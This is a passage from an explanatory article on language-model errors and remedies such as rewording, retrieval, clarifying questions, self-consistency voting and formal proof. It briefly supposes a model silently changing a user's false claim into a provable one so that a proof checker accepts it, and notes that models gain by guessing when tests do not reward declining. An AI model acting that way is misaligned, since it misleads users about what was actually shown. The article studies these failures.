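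The type of error predicts how well a remedy works, but each type doesn't necessarily need its own remedy, because outside knowledge corrected semantic illusions even more often than confabulations. The main reason to try rewording first is that it takes less work. Kim and colleagues recommend this order, and they found that most papers concluding that a model needed outside knowledge had never tested whether rewording was enough.

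Confabulations are by definition the errors that rewording does not fix, so one could object that the result is circular. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to label the errors, and that the methods saw only the original question. The difference also appeared with methods that do not reword anything.

A harder problem is that the test can count a lucky guess as knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about the train's speed and guesses 60 mph in most replies and 40 mph in a few. After enough rewordings, it will give the correct answer of 4.5 hours at least once, and the error will count as a semantic illusion. About ten rewordings were enough to make the labels fairly stable, but a stable label can still result from a lucky guess. Some of the difference between the two types may reflect only how often the model is right by chance.

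They also tried adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A single expression of doubt under any wording was enough to change the label, so these figures don't show that the model would usually decline when it lacks the knowledge. The share of semantic illusions stayed almost the same, at 64%, but it could not have fallen, because one right answer under any wording is enough for that label.

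These two types differ from the two terms of the split. Under a strict convention, both types belong to the assumption error, because the models had to recall every fact. The study is therefore most useful for choosing among remedies for the assumption error.

### Retrieval and clarifying questions

The 20% figure gives a rough idea of what retrieval might achieve. If all 180 wrong answers counted in the assumption error were confabulations, and retrieval corrected 20% of them, the gain would be 0.036. The ceiling is 0.18, and eliminating the inference error would gain about twice as much as this retrieval estimate. Stronger models with better search tools may do much better, but a realistic gain can be far below the ceiling.

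Retrieval works only if the fact exists somewhere and the system can find it. Search can't reveal the speed of an imaginary train in a textbook exercise. Kalai and colleagues add that when search finds nothing, a model still gains by guessing if the test gives no credit for declining to answer. Search may not help with miscounting letters either, since the question already contains the word. Yu and colleagues warn that poor retrieval can introduce new errors.

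Asking the user is often better when the missing fact concerns the user's own situation. Suppose a clarifying question adds a loss of 0.05 for the user's time, and the model then does as well as on complete questions, with a further loss of 0.1. In the example, q would be 0.15 and the gain 0.135. If half of the users didn't know the answer, the model would have to decline their requests, with a further loss of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Then q would be 0.25 and the gain 0.105.

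Needless questions also add less risk than needless refusals. If the model asked one before each of the other 700 answers, the risk would rise by 0.035, whereas declining all 700 would raise it by 0.14. However, the penalties behind these figures are invented, and there is little experimental evidence to replace them. Yu and colleagues note that existing tests rarely measure clarification as a separate action. Even Gu and colleagues counted requests for clarification as abstentions, so their results do not show whether asking or abstaining works better.

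### Step checks and repeated answers

Finding a bad step does not guarantee a right answer. When Abdollahi and colleagues gave models the correct result of a step they had miscalculated, the models reached the right final answer only 59% of the time. At that rate, correcting the miscalculations in the example would gain about 0.04 instead of 0.065. The gain might be smaller with a checker that finds the bad step without correcting it, or larger with one that also checks the later steps.

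Self-consistency, which keeps the most common answer from several attempts, is an easy check that works well for random errors. Suppose a model uses the correct train speed but miscalculates 20% of the time, independently in each attempt. At least three of five attempts will be wrong only 5.8% of the time.

Agreement among a model's answers can make a shared assumption look more reliable than it is. Suppose the question leaves out the train's speed, which is actually 40 mph, and the model assumes 60 mph in 80% of its attempts. A single answer is wrong 80% of the time. With five attempts, the most common answer is wrong 94% of the time, because voting makes the model's usual assumption even more likely to determine the final answer.

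In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the models still answered 9% to 20% of the questions wrong after comparing two attempts. Some of these wrong answers may come from mistakes in the comparison, but in the others the model made compatible errors in both attempts. Yu and colleagues note that a second model used as a judge can have the same problem if it comes from the same family or had similar training. Agreement is better evidence when the second answer uses a separate source, such as a timetable.

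### Formal proof

A formal proof is the strongest check on inference. Someone translates the problem into a precise language, and a program then verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises.

But the translation may not match the original problem. Suppose a user asks for a proof that the square of any positive number is larger than the number. This is false, since the square of ½ is ¼. A model might silently add the condition that the number is greater than 1, then produce a valid proof. The program would accept that proof even though the user's statement is false.

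The same thing could happen in version B. A model could translate the question as "if a train travels 180 miles at 60 mph, how long does it take?" and prove that the answer is 3 hours. The proof rules out a calculation error but doesn't support the speed, which the model introduced when it translated the question.

Yu and colleagues describe this as proving a "silently repaired statement". They cite a test that gives a translator both valid and invalid statements and checks whether translation changes their validity. A translator that turns invalid statements into valid ones is adding premises or changing the claim. Translation can also make a valid step look invalid, as it sometimes did in Ansari and Liza's study.
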